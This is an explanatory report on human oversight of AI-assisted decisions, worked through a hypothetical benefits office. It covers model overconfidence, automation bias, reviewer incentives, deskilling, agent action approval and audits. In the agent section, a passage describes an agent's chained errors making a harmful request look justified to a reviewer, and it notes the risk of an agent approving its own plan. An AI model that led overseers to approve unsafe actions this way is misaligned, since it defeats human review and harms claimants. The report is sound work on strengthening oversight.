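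To choose which claims to review, the office needs wrong outputs to carry lower confidence than right ones. Even good calibration does not ensure this. The office's system is right 98% of the time, so if it marked every output as 98% certain, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the scores would be useless for choosing claims. Researchers often measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

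Several recent studies compare how confident models say they are with how often they are right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025) used 300 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry, then had it try.

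| Study | Task | Stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | All six question sets | 88% | 79% |
| Michael and colleagues | Guessing a person's age at death to within a year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* | Forecasts made with the highest confidence | Over 90% | 73% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | Settling 87 open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% |

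In the forecasting result, about a quarter of the most confident answers were wrong, which is close to the worked example. Michael and colleagues also found that the gap between confidence and accuracy depends on difficulty. Models were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from law school admission tests, but mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions, probably because confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder. A system could therefore be underconfident when an office tests it on routine claims, but overconfident on the difficult claims that most need a person.

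Badly inflated probabilities can still be useful, as the conjectures show. ChatGPT's probabilities implied about 54 solutions, but it found nine. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70 (AUC 0.714). A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would therefore have done well to start with the highest-rated.

In other cases, a model's confidence does not rank its better answers above its worse ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could tell an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. Changing the confidence threshold for human review cannot fix this. If a model is more confident when it is wrong, an office that sends its low-confidence answers to people would have them check the better answers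 and let the worse ones through. The task was narrow, and the same models may rank their answers properly on other tasks, but the office would have to test this on its own claims.

Buyers also cannot assume that a newer model will state its confidence more accurately. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored each stated probability by its squared distance from the outcome, so lower scores are better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models scored worse than random guessing, and the worst of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among the newest. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to be underconfident on every type of question.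 This is safer than overconfidence, but it would give caseworkers more correct outputs to check and so more chances to override one wrongly.

### Correcting the system's figures

Developers have some promising ways to reduce overconfidence in models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. The paper proposes presenting the model's answer as though a user had written it, then asking the model how likely it is to be right. This improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining.

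There is evidence that a model's internal workings contain fairly accurate information about whether its answers are right, but that its stated confidence barely reflects this information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more ambitious method that reads this internal signal and adjusts the stated confidence to match, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. A deployer that rents a model usually has no access to its internal workings, so it would have to ask the provider to do this.

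The office can make a simpler correction itself. If it knows from past cases that outputs marked 90% are right 75% of the time, it can treat "90%" as 75% and set its threshold accordingly. To do this, it needs a sample of high-confidence outputs from cases where it has independently established the correct decision. The correction works only if outputs with higher confidence are still more likely to be right.

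### Trust that follows wording and length

Most people who use a language model never see the probability it assigns to an answer, so they judge the answer from the explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works. In the study, 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see.

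The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations managed only about 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations conveyed very little of the usable information about errors in those probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

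In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the confidence and length of the model's explanations. Some began by saying that the model was sure, others that it was somewhat sure or not sure. Some were long, some were short, and some gave no reasons. For the GPT-3.5 questions, long explanations typically ran to 115 words and short ones to 34. Participants trusted answers more when the wording was more confident. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong.

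These models are old, and newer ones may hedge more sensibly, but readers' habits are less likely to have changed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which users took fluent style or citations as signs of accuracy. Even experienced software developers used such shortcuts, for instance assuming code was correct because it had passed its automated tests. A caseworker could easily take a long, orderly justification for a refusal as a sign that the refusal is correct.

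Knowing that a machine produced an answer can also make professionals more lenient towards it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts the same student work with the same deliberately inaccurate score, and varied only whether the score was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the more than 1,300 participating teachers were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score if they believed an AI had given it.

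People generally seem to know that AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, in which 70% thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes and only 11% found its results very trustworthy. About three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said that they checked its output at least some of the time. These checking habits were self-reported, however, and someone who believes that AI often errs can still believe the particular answer they are given.

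### Judging one's own performance

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. They got 13.0 right on average but believed they had got 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, so on average the participants would have scored slightly better by accepting all its answers. Their confidence in individual answers was little guide to which were wrong, averaging 82% for right answers and 77% for wrong ones.

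In a second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues found that people overestimated their scores about as much without AI as with it. People using ChatGPT overestimated by 3.8 points and people working alone by 3.9, even though both groups were offered a bonus for estimating accurately. AI raised the real scores by over three points, and people's estimates rose by about as much. A previous comparison had seemed to show that AI caused the overconfidence, but it used an earlier sample who had worked without AI, whereas the second experiment had its own comparison group.

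People who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more. This result is poor evidence that literacy courses do harm, although it has attracted attention for suggesting that AI literacy makes people worse judges of themselves. The correlation was only about 0.2 in both experiments, so it accounted for about 4% of the variation. The literacy scores were also self-ratings, and people who overrate their answers may overrate their knowledge of AI for the same reason. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* found that pupils' ratings of their own AI skills did not predict how they handled the model or how well they did the task. The correlation in the two experiments also gives no support to the hope that literacy courses improve self-assessment. These results suggest that employers should not choose reviewers by how well they say they understand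 AI.

Access to AI can also make people overconfident. In the working paper *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School gave people seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some people worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot programmed to be wrong about half the time. Those with the chatbot were 77.0% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65.3% for those without. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. In a later experiment that recorded confidence for each answer, people were about as confident when the chatbot was programmed to give wrong answers as when it was programmed to give right ones.

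Something similar may happen to professionals. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 practising clinicians became more confident in their diagnoses with an AI's help, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Confidence seemed to rise more among the seven junior clinicians, from an average of 3.00 to 3.69 on a five-point scale. The study is too small to rule out a real gain in accuracy, and the juniors may have been too unsure of themselves before.

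People do not always overrate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 participants, every group on average predicted a lower score on the final test than it achieved. These studies also give only indirect evidence about how many of the AI's errors people think they would catch, because they asked people how many of their answers were right or how sure they were. An office can easily collect direct evidence by asking caseworkers to predict what share of the AI's errors they will catch, then measuring it.

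### Showing people the uncertainty

An obvious way to correct a misleading tone is to show how uncertain the system is. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that readers saw "I am not sure" only when the model's probability was low. Readers' trust then followed accuracy more closely, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong, but their own answers did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, and across the multiple-choice experiments they chose the model's answer 82% of the time.

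Professionals have more knowledge of their own to rely on when a display makes them doubt the AI's advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a medical study by Tschandl and colleagues (2020), in which AI advice with confidence scores led to more accurate diagnoses than advice without them. The trial of traffic-light ratings described earlier also supports using displays with people who can work out the right answer themselves, although those ratings did not depend on how confident the adviser was.

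A display of an AI's uncertainty is only as reliable as the AI's calibration. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cell images with an AI's help. Explanations of the AI's uncertainty tended to raise their confidence in correct, low-uncertainty predictions and lower it in wrong, high-uncertainty ones. The study reports no such improvement for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. An overconfident system produces errors of this kind, and displaying its low uncertainty can make them more persuasive.

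Lower confidence does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), experts who tried a prototype for scheduling nurses felt less confident in their decisions when it showed the uncertainty in its forecasts, but their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task. Adding the forecasts' past record did not significantly change their confidence or trust. A deployer that tests a display should therefore measure how good staff's decisions are, not just whether staff have become more cautious.

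A permanent notice that "AI can make mistakes" is weaker still, because it appears beside both right and wrong answers. Kelley and colleagues found that people disliked such general warnings and responded better to advice to check the results.

### Feedback on hits and misses

Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested feedback on 450 people recruited online. Half learned immediately after each answer whether it was right, and earned a small payment for each correct one. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without feedback or payment. They also followed its correct advice slightly more often, 92.2% of the time instead of 87.6%. They became more selective, which is much better than the general suspicion that the literacy text produced among the Estonian students.

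The experiment combined feedback with payment, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Most people who received both still followed the wrong advice. They also got immediate, certain feedback on every answer, and half the chatbot's answers were wrong. The benefits office could create similar conditions only in practice sessions, because caseworkers get so little feedback in live work.

People can make better decisions without becoming better at judging their own performance. The feedback in *Designing Against Deskilling* was meant to make people more aware of their own thinking. It reduced how much they handed over to the AI, but it did not significantly improve their predictions of their own scores or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. That seems a good reason to give caseworkers a count of the errors they caught and missed instead of encouraging them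 to reflect, though neither experiment tested such a count.

Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) suggests that organisations should train people to recognise when they are giving in to an AI. Shaw and Nave's results support a more specific recommendation, because they tested changes to pay and feedback after each answer, not this kind of training.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

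Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before the AI's recommendation appears. They can then compare the two, and the organisation can later use these records to work out whether the AI improved or worsened each reviewer's decisions.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who had already rated teaching videos reviewed an AI's ratings of them. The researchers put deliberate errors into some of the AI's ratings, and in 77% of comparisons the experts agreed with these less than with the correct ones. They detected 29% of errors that were two points out and 55% of those that were four points out. They seldom changed their own ratings afterwards, whether the AI was right or wrong, so forming a judgement early may lead people to reject good advice as well as bad.

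Whether it helps to have people answer before they see the AI's answer depends on how well they know their own limits. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's, then an explanation. Each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds that they would adopt a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. After seeing the AI's answer, they were right 49.8% of the time, although they had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time. The explanation raised their confidence without making them more accurate. With this procedure, someone who overrates their own judgement could wrongly override a better system and feel sure about it.

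Neither finding comes from comparing people who judged first with people who saw the AI's answer straight away, so the case for judging first is still mostly theoretical. Judging first also takes more time, because the caseworker has to work through the whole claim.

### Which problems training can reduce

Training staff cannot make the system less overconfident. The deployer has to choose a better-calibrated model, correct the current model's confidence scores, or stop using them to decide which cases people see. The deployer should do this before showing staff any measure of uncertainty, because staff who learn to rely on a misleading score may do worse than staff who have none.

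Training works better against excessive trust in the system, particularly when people learn how that system fails and get feedback on cases where it did. But the design is also part of the problem. If long, fluent explanations make wrong answers more convincing, shortening them is probably easier than teaching every caseworker to resist them.

The case for training is weakest for people's overconfidence in themselves. Paying people for accurate estimates did not correct it, and general AI literacy has shown no sign of doing so. Feedback on individual misses is the most plausible remedy, but the experiments that tested it on self-assessment or on wrong AI advice did not use professionals working in their own jobs. By comparison, researchers have at least tried displaying uncertainty to physicians. Until feedback is tested on professionals at work, an office should base the amount of checking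 on its measured catch rate, however confident its caseworkers feel.

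## Reviewing a decision before it takes effect

Caseworkers use their training after a recommendation appears on the screen and before the decision goes out. The EDPS considers oversight at this stage the most consequential kind, because a person can still examine the output and intervene before it harms anyone.

This reasoning holds only if the output has no effect until the reviewer has finished. The EDPS gives the example of a system that picks out people for arrest. An officer may release a wrongly identified suspect after reviewing the case, but by then the arrest has already happened. A benefits office would have the same problem if its system suspended payments while claims waited for review.

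### One control or two

In the benefits office example, the caseworker's check detects a wrong output and prevents a wrong decision. Kelly of Radical Compliance jokingly proposed calling this kind of control "detecto-preventive", and asked whether it is one hybrid control or two "in quick succession".

Kelly left the question open, but it is more useful to treat noticing an error and acting on it as two steps, because either can fail separately. In the invented benefits office, the system makes 200 errors a month and caseworkers correct 120 of them. Suppose they notice something wrong with 150 and act on 80% of those. Training that enabled them to notice all 200 would raise the share of errors corrected from 60% to 80%, if they still acted on 80% of those they noticed. Without further training, removing whatever stops caseworkers from acting on their doubts would raise it to 75%. If the office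 records only final decisions, it can't tell which of these changes it needs.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an account by Sterz and colleagues of what makes an overseer effective. The person needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (they must not be exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. All four are necessary, so a motivated expert with no power to intervene is still ineffective. A caseworker reviewing a claim needs time, skill and information that does not come from the AI to notice an error, and can act on it only with authority and an employer that does not punish staff for rejecting the AI's decision.

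### Time

Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check the grades on two exercises with 41 answers each, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for the kinds of answer to which the AI gave undeserved points, or concentrated on borderline grades. The workshops were meant to produce ideas for better interfaces and did not measure how many errors participants missed, but they show that experts given too little time may try to check everything briefly.

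The time a reviewer needs depends on the judgement they have to make. The EDPS points out that a person can quickly confirm that a photograph shows somebody driving, but needs longer to decide whether it shows an offence. Most decisions about benefits are closer to the second kind of judgement.

If a proper review of a claim took 15 minutes, the office's 10,000 monthly claims would need 2,500 hours, or about 17 full-time caseworkers. At three minutes a claim, four would be enough. An office that bought the system to save staff time will be tempted to use the shorter review, but in three minutes a caseworker can do little more than read the system's recommendation and the reasons it gives. The caseworker has no time to compare payslips or telephone an employer, and so also lacks independent evidence.

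### Information that does not come from the AI

Someone who sees only the AI's answer and its explanation can check whether the two are consistent, but not whether the answer is right. Even when independent evidence is available, the AI's answer can affect how people use that evidence.

The 27 radiologists in the mammography experiment described earlier could see each image, so they had all the evidence they needed to disagree with the AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues also tested a moderately experienced group, which comes between the other two in the table.

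| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Moderate experience helped very little, which matters to employers because most of their reviewers are unlikely to be among the most experienced in the field. Inexperienced radiologists were also especially likely to follow the AI when it made an image look more suspicious than it was. However, the experiment did not include readings without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging reports, so some of the drop may have come from images that were hard to rate anyway rather than from the wrong suggestions.

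*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include that comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, and in some cases the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. In those cases, 19 of the inexperienced readers' 30 ratings were "unremarkable" without AI, but only seven were with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Being very experienced seems to have protected readers completely here but only partly in the mammography experiment, though with only nine readers across three groups, the study is too small to show why.

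People can fail to use the evidence in front of them because an incorrect AI suggestion leads them to examine it less. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

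A benefits caseworker cannot independently check an AI system's eligibility recommendation by reading the same system's summary of the applicant's payslips. If the system overlooks a second job when it reads the file, the error will appear in both the recommendation and the summary, so the two will agree. Reviewers therefore need access to the original documents and enough time to read them.

### Errors that seldom occur

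Reviewers of a good system find few errors, and the EDPS warns that people become less vigilant when errors are rare. Psychologists have measured a similar effect in visual search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

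Reading a benefit claim differs from searching a picture, so the effect may not be the same size, but it probably runs in the same direction. In the invented office, accepting the recommendation will nearly always be right. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that repeated good experience can raise people's reliance on a system faster than its reliability justifies, while serious failures are too rare to correct that reliance.

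Catch rates from experiments call for caution, because reviewers who do badly when errors are common might do worse at work, where errors are rare. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of women with and without cancer, a far higher share with cancer than screening normally finds.

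It also changes the earlier calculation about buying a better model, which assumed that caseworkers would still catch 60% of the errors and let through 40 wrong decisions a month instead of 80. If they became less vigilant and caught only 40% of the 100 remaining errors, they would let through 60, and the office would get only half the improvement it expected. The better model would still be worth having, because the gain would disappear only if the catch rate fell to 20%.

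### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

Reviewers do not always follow a faulty system. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some of its inputs, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

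The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even for high-risk cases in which they needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation to investigate. The result is unusually relevant to deployers because the workers did this in their ordinary work, without an experimenter telling them to expect errors.

The workers' conditions probably explain much of this. They knew what the caller had alleged, which the algorithm did not take into account. They could also look up the family's records and see the correct history, even if the fault had distorted it in the score. The county treated the score as one consideration among several and left workers real discretion.

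However, the study counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the algorithm should have produced, whether or not it was wrong about the child. The workers might have had more trouble noticing an error built into the model itself, because no record would have contradicted it. They also often departed from correct scores, so the study does not show that they were right whenever they disagreed with the algorithm. Even so, it is good evidence that people can notice bad outputs in live work when they have their own source of information and permission to use it.

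### Authority to refuse

Polish job centres formally had a similar arrangement. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received, and advisers could change the category. According to the EDPS, advisers had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. The way the system presented its results also made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

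The managers' behaviour is the most important part of this case for other deployers. Even if the rules let advisers change a category, advisers have little authority to do so when their managers forbid it. Better training would not have solved this, and might only have made advisers more aware of mistakes they could not correct.

Reviewers can also lack authority in practice when no rule forbids them to override the system. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system if they fear the consequences should it later prove right. Caseworkers often risk more by overriding a correct recommendation than by accepting a wrong one, because they can blame a wrong recommendation on the system. The office adds to this imbalance if it asks them to justify every override but never an acceptance. It could ask for a short reason in both cases, at least for refusals of benefit, where a mistake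 does the most harm to the claimant.

The authority to override an AI is also of limited use to reviewers who don't know when their employer wants them to use it. The human resources and banking professionals in the European Commission's experiment on discriminatory AI asked for better guidance on when to override the AI's recommendations.

### Incentives

Kelly predicts that staff who are paid to reach output targets will give an AI system less attention than staff who are paid to make sure it runs well. Robodebt, the Australian government's automated debt recovery scheme, is an example. Between 2016 and 2019, it compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review. The EDPS says that these employees had the theoretical power to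 override the system and understood enough to do so. It attributes the lack of proper review partly to policies and performance targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested what professionals do when an AI's advice is discriminatory. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game that involved repaying a loan, and the professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done well.

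About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got advice from a "generic" AI that considered both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those who used the discriminatory AI discriminated against them. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the bias by nationality.

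Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so blind obedience does not explain these results. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people were reluctant to follow the AI and partly used their freedom to follow their own preferences, such as Germans' preference for German applicants. Judged by their override rate, participants would have looked like independent reviewers, but they did not use that independence to remove discrimination.

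Incentives may have contributed, because participants earned money for choosing applicants who performed well and nothing for being fair. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. It would be most useful for deployers to know whether participants would have corrected more discrimination if their employer had asked and paid them to, but the experiment did not test this.

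### nH Predict

The dispute over nH Predict concerns a more direct incentive, a target for staff to follow the algorithm's estimates. The algorithm predicts how long a patient will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. naviHealth, owned by the American health company UnitedHealth Group, uses it when managing care for Medicare Advantage plans. These are private plans that provide benefits under Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for older people.

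In March 2023, Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news organisation STAT, described a patient named Walter, whose insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth to manage nursing home care. The algorithm had predicted that Walter would stay 16.6 days. Two days before the insurer stopped paying, a naviHealth medical director cited this estimate in arguing that she had recovered enough that she no longer qualified.

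STAT later obtained internal documents about staff targets. In 2022, naviHealth told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One former case manager told STAT she had lost her job for missing it and for falling behind with her paperwork. *Denied by AI*, STAT's summary of its series for the Online Journalism Awards, describes the 1% as an overall target, so it may not have applied to each patient. For a single predicted stay of 16.6 days, a 3% target would have allowed a difference of about half a day, and a 1% target about four hours.

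The reporting also suggests a second reviewer did not solve the problem. When employees argued that patients needed more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

UnitedHealth gives a different account. It told Healthcare Dive that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of each patient's plan. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a "care support tool" that helps patients and staff plan ahead. Care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists or other licensed professionals, may approve care but not deny it. If they can't establish that care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122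 medical directors. The directors, who are physicians with eight to twelve weeks of company training, review the patient's clinical information and decide.

Patients and the estates of deceased patients are suing UnitedHealth and naviHealth in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. Their remaining claims concern breach of contract, because the plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court has not decided whether nH Predict made them instead. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on how care coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined, and on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict.

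The order cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care following a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That increase does not show how many denials were wrong, or whether the algorithm caused them rather than other changes that came with naviHealth. The case was still ongoing in August 2026, when the patients filed the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026).

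Both accounts could be partly true. A physician may decide every denial while a target still influences which cases reach the physician. A care coordinator who believes a patient needs another week can approve it, but referring the case is safer for the coordinator if longer stays count against them. The personnel documents might reveal this pressure, which checking who signed the denial would not, so they matter as much to the quality of the review as the physicians' qualifications do.

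### Keeping the skill to judge alone

Reviewers can also lose their ability to judge without the AI, because using it gives them less practice. The best-known evidence comes from endoscopists, the doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. During a colonoscopy, an AI system can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied what happened to colonoscopies done without this help after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021.

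The study that Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* covered 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 experienced endoscopists, 795 in the three months before AI was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding one were 31% lower.

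The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not report how long endoscopists spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. However, the later group had more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, and this difference should have raised the detection rate.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate for inexperienced endoscopists rose from 31.9%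 to 36.3%, but this increase disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss of skill, but its results do not fit a loss as large as the one found in Poland.

The endoscopists in the Norwegian study had stopped using AI altogether, while those in the Polish study were still using it in some of their other colonoscopies. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Doctors who work with AI every day may search less actively without having forgotten how.

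That would be reassuring for a hospital that plans to switch its AI off, but less so for a deployer that relies on live review, because its reviewers work with the AI every day. If the Polish result is real, reviewers are at their weakest in the conditions where they have to catch errors. However, neither study measured how well endoscopists noticed the AI's mistakes, and a doctor who finds fewer growths alone may still find more with the AI's help. A benefits office could have caseworkers decide some claims without an AI recommendation, which would give them practice and show whether their unaided judgement was getting worse.

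### Approving the actions of AI agents

Live review becomes harder still when the AI is an agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions. A benefits agent might search records, request documents, change a claimant's file, calculate an award, send a letter and stop a payment. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a small mistake in an agent's reasoning leads to an action rather than just a wrong sentence. Some actions are hard to reverse, and the agent may take the next one within seconds.

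If the agent takes 30 actions on each of the office's 10,000 monthly claims and asks a caseworker to approve every action, the office will have 300,000 requests a month. Spending five seconds on each, which is hardly enough time to read it, would take about 417 hours. If the office required approval only for the letter and the change in payment, it would have 20,000 requests, and caseworkers could spend 75 seconds on each in the same number of hours. Requiring fewer approvals could therefore make review more thorough, provided that the office chose the right actions to review.

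People who use agents a lot seem to move away from approving every action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, new users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may instead have been supervising it by watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. The figures do not show whether experienced users stopped more harmful actions. Software developers can also usually undo a bad change more easily than a claimant can recover from a missed payment.

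Kasneci and Kasneci propose matching the review to the risk. An agent could take low-risk actions alone. Medium-risk actions would need explicit confirmation from a person who has been shown the evidence, and high-risk actions would need independent verification. The authorisation would have to come from outside the model, so that an agent could not approve its own plan. They have not tested this recommendation, but it would let an office use its limited reviewing time on the actions that matter most.

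It is difficult to decide which actions need review before they take effect. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a series of steps can become unsafe even though each looks acceptable alone. For example, an AI agent handling benefits claims might misread a date while searching records, copy it into the claimant's file and use it to calculate the award. By the time the agent asks for permission to stop the payment, the file supports the request. A caseworker who checks only that file would approve it, so the request has to include the original document and a record of what the agent has changed.

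## Auditing whether a deployed system performs as intended

In live review, caseworkers check one claim at a time, and in the invented benefits office they miss 80 wrong decisions every month. In a performance audit, auditors examine a sample of claims after the office has decided them. They can find errors that caseworkers missed and check whether the system is getting worse. For both, the office must have stated what it wants the system to achieve, and auditors must be able to find out what the right decisions were.

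### The steps of an audit

An auditor needs a measurable standard, which a purpose such as "to make decisions faster and more accurate" does not provide. The office using the system could require, for example, that in any month no more than 2% of recommendations differ from the decision a trained official would reach with the full file and the rules then in force. It could set separate limits for wrong refusals and wrong awards, since they do different kinds of harm. It should choose the limits before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the system achieves.

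The auditor then needs logs that record, for each claim, the information the system used, the model version, the system's recommendation and stated confidence, and the caseworker's final decision. If the office keeps only the final decision, an auditor can't tell whether the system was right or a caseworker corrected it. AI agents need fuller logs because they take many actions on each claim. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend recording the evidence the agent used for each action, any signs of uncertainty at the time, and the rule that authorised the action.

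The auditor draws a random sample from these logs, because the cases that are easiest to collect are unrepresentative. Appeals are mostly about refusals, and files flagged by caseworkers are those where somebody has already noticed a problem. The auditor also has to sample from all outputs, including any that went out without human review.

Next, an official decides each sampled claim again from the original documents, without seeing what the system recommended. Having two officials decide some of the claims separately is useful because it shows how often officials disagree. If they disagree on 5% of these claims, a measured error rate of 2% or 3% may reflect differences between officials as much as errors by the system.

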